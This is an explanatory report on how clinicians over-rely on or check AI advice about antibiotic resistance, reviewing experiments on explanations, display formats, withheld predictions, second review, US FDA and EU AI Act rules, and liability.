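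The explanation made almost no difference to how much the doctors changed their doses in response to the advice. The experiment can't show whether those changes were good or bad, because the cases had no agreed correct dose. Doctors' ratings of the explanations also did not predict how closely they followed the advice, so a hospital can't rely on satisfaction surveys to judge whether explanations work. Some participants said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible.

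Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the influential parts of the image. The further gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

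Clinicians may not look at an explanation at all. In the British experiment on switching from a drip to tablets, *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, participants used explanations 9% of the time, or on about 23 of 252 occasions if each had advice for half of the vignettes. With so little use, the experiment can't show whether reading an explanation improves a decision. The researchers expect explanations to play a minor role at the bedside, and think adoption will depend on ease of use and on trust built mainly through clinical evidence.

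A low rate of use could be sensible if clinicians opened explanations only when advice surprised them. But a clinician who hadn't read the woman's letter would not be surprised by her 4%, and so would not open the explanation.

### Making a check cheaper

One reply to these results is that researchers have mostly tested the wrong kind of explanation. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, a person told by software that a maze has a route to the exit would have to solve the maze to check, but if the software draws the route, the person can follow it with a finger in seconds.

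Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five comparisons with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also happened when people saw the AI's advice and confidence score without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations were verifiable, and none of the five successful tasks was a treatment decision.

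*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it lowers that effort. In the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile, a useful explanation reduces *c*, the effort of checking.

A dated link to the earlier culture would let the doctor check the evidence behind a high estimate. Suppose the screen shows a 40% risk of resistance and a line reading "*E. coli* resistant to ceftriaxone, urine, 9 June". With one click, she can open the laboratory report and confirm the patient's name, the drug and the date. A bar labelled "earlier resistant culture" would leave her to search for the report.

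A low estimate is harder to support, because there is often no resistant culture to link to. The tool could state which records it searched, for example "no resistant culture at this hospital since 2019; other hospitals not searched". In the earlier example of 600 patients with a 4% estimate, a doctor must check 100 patients to find one resistant infection that a letter would reveal. If the statement prompts the doctor to ask a 30-second question about treatment elsewhere instead of searching outside records for five minutes, and patients remember that treatment, the 100 checks take 50 minutes instead of more than eight hours.

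Some popular types of explanation also don't let a doctor confirm that the advice suits her patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used four of these for dosing advice: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important factors, and the three most influential training examples.

People often don't open links to evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people clicked on an AI system's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 non-experts judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the evidence documents in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, but used it less when the software also supplied a written explanation. A hospital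 might therefore do better to show the date, microbe and result of the last culture on the prescribing screen than to put them behind a link or a written explanation.

Evidence can also make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The harm occurred mainly when the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 of 25 times when they judged that none of the sources supported the model's answer, but only 8 of 23 times when at least one source seemed to support it.

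These are small numbers, and someone already half persuaded by an answer may more readily see support for it. Still, the same thing could happen with the woman's estimate. The tool might show 4% beside a genuine culture result from two years ago showing susceptibility to ceftriaxone. The doctor might open the report, find it accurate and stop looking without checking the letter, which is the source that matters.

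### Number, band, range or instruction

The next table shows four ways to display the woman's estimate.

| Form | Example | What it allows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "4% risk of resistance" | Comparison with the doctor's own threshold | Missing records |
| Risk band | "Low risk" | Quick reading | Whether the risk is 1% or 9% |
| Range | "2% to 7%" | A sense of the model's uncertainty | Facts the model never had |
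| Instruction | "Give ceftriaxone" | Immediate action, or clear disagreement | The probability and the weighing of harms |

A "low risk" label for any probability below 10% is precise enough for a stable patient with a threshold of 20%. It is too coarse for a patient in septic shock with a threshold of 2%, because the clinician should choose different drugs at risks of 1% and 9%.

A range usually reflects only the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, although it looks more trustworthy than a single number. With the letter, the woman's risk is about 40%, far outside the range of 2% to 7%. A more useful display might give two numbers, such as 3% if no other hospital has grown a resistant microbe and 40% if one recently has. The doctor would then know to ask about results from other hospitals. None of the experiments described here tested such a display.

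Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared AI advice worded as instructions with advice worded as descriptions. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of invented calls to a mental health crisis line. For each call, participants chose between medical help and the police. They were to call the police only if the man in the summary might turn violent. Some participants saw advice from a language model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("you should call for police help") or a flag for risk of violence, with no flag if the model favoured medical help.

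Clinicians without AI showed no detectable bias. With biased instructions, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25). With biased flags, they were 1.12 times as high (0.76 to 1.65). These intervals overlap, so they do not establish on their own that flags are safer. There is clearer evidence that clinicians followed the biased model's instructions more than its flags. An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag left them about the same (0.87).

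Flags also weakened the effect of good advice. When the model was unbiased, an instruction multiplied the odds by 2.74 and a flag by only 1.57. A hospital that replaces "give ceftriaxone" with "low risk of resistance" might therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Adam and colleagues regard risk scores as similar to flags, because neither recommends an action. But a score works much like an instruction if a hospital's guideline assigns a drug to each range of scores.

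A later paper, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found an advantage for the more direct form. In its experiment, critical care physicians saw one recommended treatment, several options to consider, or options to avoid. They chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation and 42.9% with options to avoid. The rate without AI was 47.1%, which did not differ significantly from either. The researchers had expected the less prescriptive forms to protect physicians from poor advice.

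Physicians who always followed the recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often improved on it by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. But they chose the exact treatment recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Choosing between ceftriaxone and meropenem leaves less room to adjust a bad suggestion than choosing a dose does, so the benefit may not carry over to antibiotics.

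### How a tool decides to withhold an estimate

Selective prediction shows the model's output only where it is likely to be reliable. The simplest rule withholds probabilities near the decision threshold. If that threshold is 10%, a tool might withhold every estimate between 5% and 20%, where a modest error would change the choice of drug. Developers can also train several models and withhold the estimate when the models disagree, or withhold it when few patients in the training data resemble the new one. Some systems use past decisions to predict when a human is likely to do better than the model.

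In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the first rule would withhold the estimate for the 300 with a 12% risk and show it for the other 700. It would not help the woman, because her 4% estimate is well below the range and would still appear. A rule that withheld estimates for patients with no previous records at the hospital might withhold hers, but it would also do so for every other new patient.

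Developers usually evaluate rules for withholding predictions by simulation. They combine the model's results on the cases where it shows a prediction with doctors' unaided results on the rest. This assumes that doctors who know the tool has withheld its estimate will decide as they would without the tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

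Clinicians again assessed patients with respiratory failure, and they chose treatments as well as diagnoses (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD). Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with AI. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software withheld 28 of the 135 predictions for the 45 patients and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. Half of the withheld predictions were for pneumonia. Clinicians in this group had to confirm that they understood the message meant neither yes nor no.

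The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so about nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. No real tool could identify its own errors so accurately. The next table shows treatment decisions for those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
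| Patients who needed the treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its level without AI. But missed treatment stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and significantly higher than when they worked alone.

The evidence for those extra misses is inconclusive. The rate of missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when predictions were withheld, but the rise was not statistically significant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the later misses. Diagnostic accuracy, the planned main outcome, fell from 63% without AI to 53% with the wrong predictions, but was 62% when predictions were withheld.

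Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that they understood it. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the group that had used such tools was also older and included more physicians.

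### What withholding could mean for resistant infections

In antibiotic choice, a missed treatment means giving ceftriaxone for a resistant infection, and an unnecessary one means giving meropenem when it isn't needed. The results below are for 500 hypothetical patients, 100 of them with resistant infections, for whom a tool's advice would mostly be wrong. They assume that doctors would err at the same rates as in the respiratory failure experiment.

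| | No tool | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant infections treated with ceftriaxone | 31 | 41 | 42 |
| Needless courses of meropenem | 160 | 220 | 164 |
| Total harm if an ineffective drug counts as 9 units | 439 | 589 | 542 |
| Total harm if an ineffective drug counts as 4 units | 284 | 384 | 332 |

At either ratio, withholding wrong advice does less harm than showing it, almost entirely because it prevents 56 needless courses of meropenem. It hardly helps the patients with resistant infections, 11 more of whom receive a drug that doesn't work than if there were no tool.

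A hospital would have to weigh that loss against the benefit for patients whose estimates the tool still shows. In the experiment, the predictions that the software never withheld were 91% accurate, and they raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 76% to between 81% and 83%. A real rule would withhold many correct estimates along with the wrong ones, losing part of this gain.

With antibiotics, the opposite errors might also occur. The table is based on the assumption that doctors tend to take a blank as reassurance. An anxious doctor might read it as a sign of danger and order meropenem, which would mean fewer missed infections but more unnecessary broad-spectrum treatment. The screen layout could influence which type of error occurs. If the screen shows percentages for five drugs and a blank for ceftriaxone, the doctor may choose among the five.

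## Sign-off, second review and responsibility

A clinician must sign the order before the patient gets an antibiotic, whatever the tool shows. A pharmacist or infection specialist may review the order later, and hospitals often ask doctors to review the drug again after two or three days. The record includes the name of each person who approved the order and the time they did so. Whether they checked anything depends on what information they had, how much time they had to review it, and what the software required before they could approve the order.

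### Deciding before the advice appears

A tool could hide its 4% estimate until the doctor has entered her own choice of drug. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject the safer version.

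Everett and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) tested the order of steps in a trial of 70 clinicians, who diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Average accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians using conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored 90%, so deferring to it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence about how the order affects clinicians who receive wrong advice.

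Clinicians who decide before seeing the model's output do not reliably keep a correct answer. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had answered correctly on their own gave up that answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

It might also make people resist good advice. Doctors in the INSPIRE trials had already ordered a drug when the prompt appeared, and they overrode most prompts, although few of their patients had resistant infections.

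The benefit for the 71-year-old woman depends on whether her doctor has read the letter before making the first choice. The software does not make the doctor look for it. If the doctor has read it, she will enter meropenem, and the 4% will then conflict with a decision she can defend. If she has not, she will probably enter ceftriaxone, see the 4% and feel reassured.

Recording the doctor's choice both before and after the advice would still let a hospital count switches from an effective drug to an ineffective one, at least for patients whose cultures grew something. The extra step might take only a few seconds, but the software should let the doctor skip it for a patient in septic shock.

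### Default buttons and written reasons

Software also determines which choice takes the least effort. The INSPIRE prompt, for instance, let doctors switch to the narrower drug with one click, so they could follow wrong advice as easily as good advice.

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three measures to reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help, such as colds and acute bronchitis. Two of the measures were offering clinicians an easy alternative to antibiotics and asking them to write a reason for prescribing them. The researchers randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of the three measures for 18 months.

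With "suggested alternatives", the screen listed other treatments the doctor could order. With "accountable justification", it prompted her to type a reason for prescribing an antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's record. If she typed nothing, the record showed that she had given no justification. With "peer comparison", doctors received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues whose prescribing was least often inappropriate.

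| | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control practices | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Asking doctors to write down their reasons worked, but the trial can't show whether they thought harder about each patient or simply wanted to avoid an awkward note in the record. The difference hardly matters for a cold, because an antibiotic is almost never the right treatment and the doctor has all the information she needs to see that.

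The choice between ceftriaxone and meropenem is different because the tool's advice can be wrong. If doctors have to give a reason only when they reject the advice, accepting it becomes easier, and the annotation experiment described at the start suggests that people would then correct fewer errors. A doctor who has read the woman's letter can type "resistant *E. coli* at another hospital" in a few seconds, but the requirement cannot catch the mistake of a doctor who hasn't read it, because she accepts the advice and never has to explain anything.

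A better design might ask every doctor one specific question, such as "Has another hospital found resistant bacteria?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "could not find out". A doctor could still click "no" without asking, but she would be recording something untrue about her patient, which is harder to do casually than accept a suggestion. Without the third answer, the doctor of a patient like the confused man who arrives alone would have to guess. None of the experiments described here tested such a question.

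The time staff spend answering prompts depends on how often the prompts appear. Weir, Hinder and colleagues (2024), in *A complex ePrescribing antimicrobial stewardship-based (ePAMS+) intervention for hospitals*, counted 24,884 antibiotic orders during 1,958 admissions to two English hospitals, or nearly 13 per admission. If each order required a 20-second answer, staff would spend about 138 hours answering, or about four minutes per admission. With only one prompt per admission, they would spend about 11 hours in total.

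### A second person

A pharmacist or infection specialist can notice what the prescriber missed, and doctors seem much more willing to take advice from a colleague than from a prompt. *Acceptance of pharmacist-led stewardship recommendations for patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Walker, Schulte and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinicians accepted 693 of 959 recommendations (72%). One pharmacist, working half-time and remotely, made them all over 15 months for six Cleveland Clinic hospitals, mostly by secure chat. In the INSPIRE pneumonia trial, doctors switched drugs after only 12.5% of prompts.

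These figures are not directly comparable, because the pharmacist and the prompt gave different advice at different times.

| | INSPIRE pneumonia prompt | Cleveland pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the doctor orders a broad drug, within 72 hours of admission | Once the patient is stable |
| Evidence | Estimated risk of resistance | Recovery and culture results |
| Advice | Use a narrower drug | Use a narrower drug, switch to tablets, shorten the course or stop |
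| Recipients | Doctors of all patients below the risk threshold | Doctors of patients the pharmacist selected |

To qualify for a recommendation, patients needed blood cultures that had stayed negative for 48 hours, a respiratory culture showing that a narrower drug would work, or both. Their doctors therefore had much better evidence than a doctor choosing the first dose. Only 181 of the recommendations were for a narrower drug, and clinicians accepted 141 of those (78%). They accepted recommendations to shorten treatment least often (65%). The most common reason for refusing a recommendation was that the patient still had symptoms.

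The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many clinicians would have made the same changes without a message, and it doesn't show whether they checked the pharmacist's advice. Of the 150 clinicians who received at least three recommendations, 41 accepted every one. They may have judged each one to be sound, or deferred to the pharmacist as others defer to software.

Expert review also takes a lot of time. A half-time post over 15 months comes to roughly 1,300 hours, or about 80 minutes for each recommendation, including time spent reading the charts of patients who needed no change. The pharmacist made recommendations in 685 (11.5%) of 5,964 admissions. The pharmacist worked only on weekdays, so a similar service would not have reviewed the woman's order on Saturday evening.

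A second reviewer helps most when she has information the first person lacked. Suppose 100 patients each have a letter that contradicts a 4% estimate, and their doctors find 20 of the letters. If a pharmacist asks the other 80 patients about care elsewhere and finds a fifth of their letters, that adds 16. If she reads only the hospital record and the same 4% estimate, she finds none, and the record would show two approvals for each of the 80 patients, both based on the same incomplete information.

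A second approval can also create false confidence. The doctor may treat the pharmacist's agreement as new evidence even when the pharmacist relied on the same probability estimate. A hospital could make the review more independent by asking the pharmacist to choose a drug before seeing the estimate or the doctor's order.

Pharmacists also use sources that a prescriber may not have had time to open. At the hospitals Weir and colleagues studied, pharmacists compared patients' medicines with general practitioners' records. The comparison could reveal a recent course of antibiotics missing from the hospital's files.

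### The review after two or three days

Culture results provide the first strong evidence that does not depend on the patient's history. If technicians plate the woman's urine at 8 p.m. on Saturday, the susceptibility result will arrive at about 1 p.m. on Monday, based on the median speed Theparee and colleagues measured. That is in time for a review 48 hours after the first dose. If she is on ceftriaxone and the bacteria are resistant, her doctor can change the drug. If a misfiled culture led another patient's doctor to order meropenem, that patient's own result may show that a narrower drug would work.

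This review can correct a wrong choice even if nobody questioned the advice on Saturday. But it may come too late for a patient in septic shock. It can also come too early, because some results take longer than 48 hours. If the doctor clicks "continue" because the result is not ready, the software needs to prompt them again when it arrives.

The review is much weaker when no culture has grown anything. In the pneumonia study by Walker and colleagues, staff took blood cultures in 64% of admissions and respiratory cultures in 24%. Blood cultures were positive in 474 admissions and respiratory cultures in 463, so at least 84% of admissions had no positive result from either. Negative cultures can still support narrower treatment, as they did for many of the pharmacist's recommendations. But if nobody took a culture, the doctor has to judge by the patient's recovery.

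A patient's recovery is a poor guide to whether the first drug was right, and doctors are understandably reluctant to change a treatment that seems to be working. If doctors take the tool's low estimate of resistance as a reason not to send a culture, more of them could have to judge the drug by the patient's recovery, and they would lose the best chance of discovering that the estimate was wrong.

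*ePAMS+* was an attempt to build the review into prescribing software. When doctors ordered an antibiotic, they recorded the suspected site of infection and how certain they were that the patient was infected. A prompt to review the drug appeared 48 hours later, with links to laboratory results. The researchers introduced the software at two hospitals in one English NHS trust in autumn 2022.

Staff completed only 28 review records during 600 admissions after the tool was introduced, and only 16 of those included information about the reviewer's decision. Doctors probably carried out other reviews without recording them in the tool.

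Uptake was low for practical reasons. Use was optional, and doctors had to open the tool from a separate menu, not the usual list of medicines. The hospitals were so short of staff that the trust declared an emergency soon after the launch. None of the clinicians interviewed had taken the online training. The software accepted only one antibiotic at a time, so a doctor who wanted two had to sign the first order and start again. The researchers saw a risk that an interruption at that point could leave the second drug unordered.

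Doctors who did use *ePAMS+* generally found the reminder helpful. Many patients started antibiotics in an assessment ward and then moved, so a different doctor had to do the review. Recording how certain the first doctor was gave the next one some idea of whether the diagnosis of infection had been firm or a guess. A resistance tool could also pass on the model's estimate and anything the first doctor knew that the model had not used.

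Weir and colleagues conclude that future versions of the tool should be compulsory. Their trial was too small and disrupted to test whether the tool improved treatment, and compulsory use would guarantee only that someone completes the form. They also cite the earlier ARK programme, which supported antibiotic reviews without this software. In that programme, timely reviews rose to 99% of prescriptions, and doctors promptly stopped 35%. Continuing an antibiotic is often correct, so the difference between these figures does not measure neglect. However, a hospital that tracked only the percentage of timely reviews would learn little about their quality.

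Adding compulsory steps can also make people less attentive. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automation complacency* that clinicians may experience verification tasks as needless rubber-stamping, which adds to their fatigue.

### What US rules require

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check advice helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

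1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a revision on 6 January 2026 replaced the 2022 version. The National Law Review noted that the new text still discussed urgent decisions under the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by mistake. The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, corrects this. The agency now considers urgency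 mainly under the fourth criterion.

For software to meet that criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which information the tool uses, how the developers built and tested it, and what is unknown about the individual patient. In one example, about kidney failure, the output shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. That might not help the woman with the letter, because a tool designed to read only one hospital's records would not flag a culture from elsewhere as missing.

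The FDA defines automation bias much as researchers do. It states that the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, citing a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems. Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathology professionals is consistent with this claim, but the time limit had only a small effect.

For this reason, the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion. Such software is a device, which the agency can regulate. The FDA's examples include a sepsis alarm.

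The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a score for the risk of future heart attacks and similar events, but not a score for the risk in the next 24 hours. Another example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA would regulate this software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

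The antibiotic example closely resembles a resistance tool, but it does not settle how the FDA would treat one in an emergency department. The woman needs her first dose urgently, especially if she is in septic shock. If she is stable, doctors might reasonably disagree about which drug to give, so ceftriaxone may not be the only appropriate option. In that case, a tool that names one drug could fail the third criterion, while one that gives a ranked list could meet it.

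The legal test concerns what the software is meant to make possible, not what clinicians do with it. A developer could provide every document the FDA recommends even if few doctors opened them, just as few opened the explanations in the British switching experiment. The FDA also says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the fourth criterion. A test with deliberately wrong estimates would be more informative because it would show whether clinicians can use the information to catch an error.

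### What European rules will require

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. Like the US test, it focuses on what people are able to do. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, so it would not require a hospital to have a second person review antibiotic choices.

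Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date, the high-risk rules now start on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
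- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, listed in Annex I

According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the 2028 date applies to AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law. Their manufacturers have 12 more months to comply. A resistance tool that guides treatment would probably belong to this group, but software that does not need this assessment might not have to comply with Article 14 at all.

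The requirements could still change before then. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows limits on Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where device law provides equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

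Manufacturers also lack agreed technical standards for most of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament timeline lists only one finished standard as of October 2026, which covers quality management. Until there is a standard for human oversight, manufacturers have no agreed way to show that their screens keep doctors "aware" of automation bias. Regulators might accept a warning label, or they might expect evidence from user tests.

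### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

The argument for holding the prescriber responsible is that she is best able to protect the patient. She can ask questions, examine the woman, reject the advice and explain her decision. If her signature carried no responsibility, she would have less reason to look for the letter. Janhonen and colleagues list greater accountability among the ways to reduce complacency. The patient also has a named doctor to ask when treatment fails. Without one, the hospital could blame the tool, and its developer could reply that the tool only gave advice.

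The opposing argument is that a signature can put the blame on someone who had no realistic chance of finding the error. Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", in which software effectively decides and a clinician approves the result. They argue that this happens when an algorithm is too complex for anyone to assess all the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable clinical time. If a vendor sells a product as support but time pressure leads clinicians to use it as a substitute, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the outcome.

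It is probably too strict to hold a doctor responsible only if she could follow the model's calculation. A fairer test is whether she could have found the particular fact that made the estimate wrong. No doctor can follow 500 decision trees at the bedside, but she can discover that the model left out an important culture without reproducing its calculation.

| Why the estimate was wrong | Who could have found out before the first dose |
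|---|---|
| The patient had a letter from another hospital | The prescriber, by asking |
| The record contained another patient's culture | The prescriber, by opening the report |
| A confused patient could not describe earlier treatment | Possibly nobody |
| Local resistance had risen since training | The hospital, by comparing predictions with results |
| The developer had trained the model on faulty labels | The developer |

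If the prescriber is responsible for everything she signs, she is responsible for all five. She could realistically have prevented only the first two, and even that depends on her working conditions. If a hospital gives her two minutes per patient and a screen showing only "low risk", it shares responsibility for her not asking about the letter.

Fear of blame can also distort the choice of drug, because a patient is far more likely to complain about an ineffective antibiotic than about a needlessly broad one. A doctor worried about a lawsuit might choose meropenem despite a sound 4% estimate. The INSPIRE researchers thought that storing the estimate in the record eased this worry. But a stored estimate could count against a doctor who overrode it for a good reason without recording that reason.

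Negligence claims generally depend on whether a clinician acted as a reasonable professional would have in the same situation. As these tools become common, a court might have to decide whether it was unreasonable to ignore an estimate, or to follow one without asking about other hospitals. The FDA's criteria determine whether software is a device, and Article 14 sets design requirements, but neither determines who compensates the patient.

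Claims can also target organisations. Janhonen and colleagues cite a lawsuit against the insurer United Healthcare over its use of an algorithm for discharge planning. They describe how such an algorithm might recommend discharging a patient who can't walk on level ground when its data don't show that the patient's building has stairs. As with the woman's letter, the patient could easily supply the missing fact. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so patients may be able to claim against the manufacturer of a defective tool. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

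To judge any of these cases fairly, an investigator would need to know what the doctor saw, which a signed order for ceftriaxone does not show. The hospital would also have to keep the model's estimate and version, the list of records the model searched, and anything the doctor added. An investigator could then distinguish a doctor who ignored a letter from one who asked about other hospitals and got no answer.
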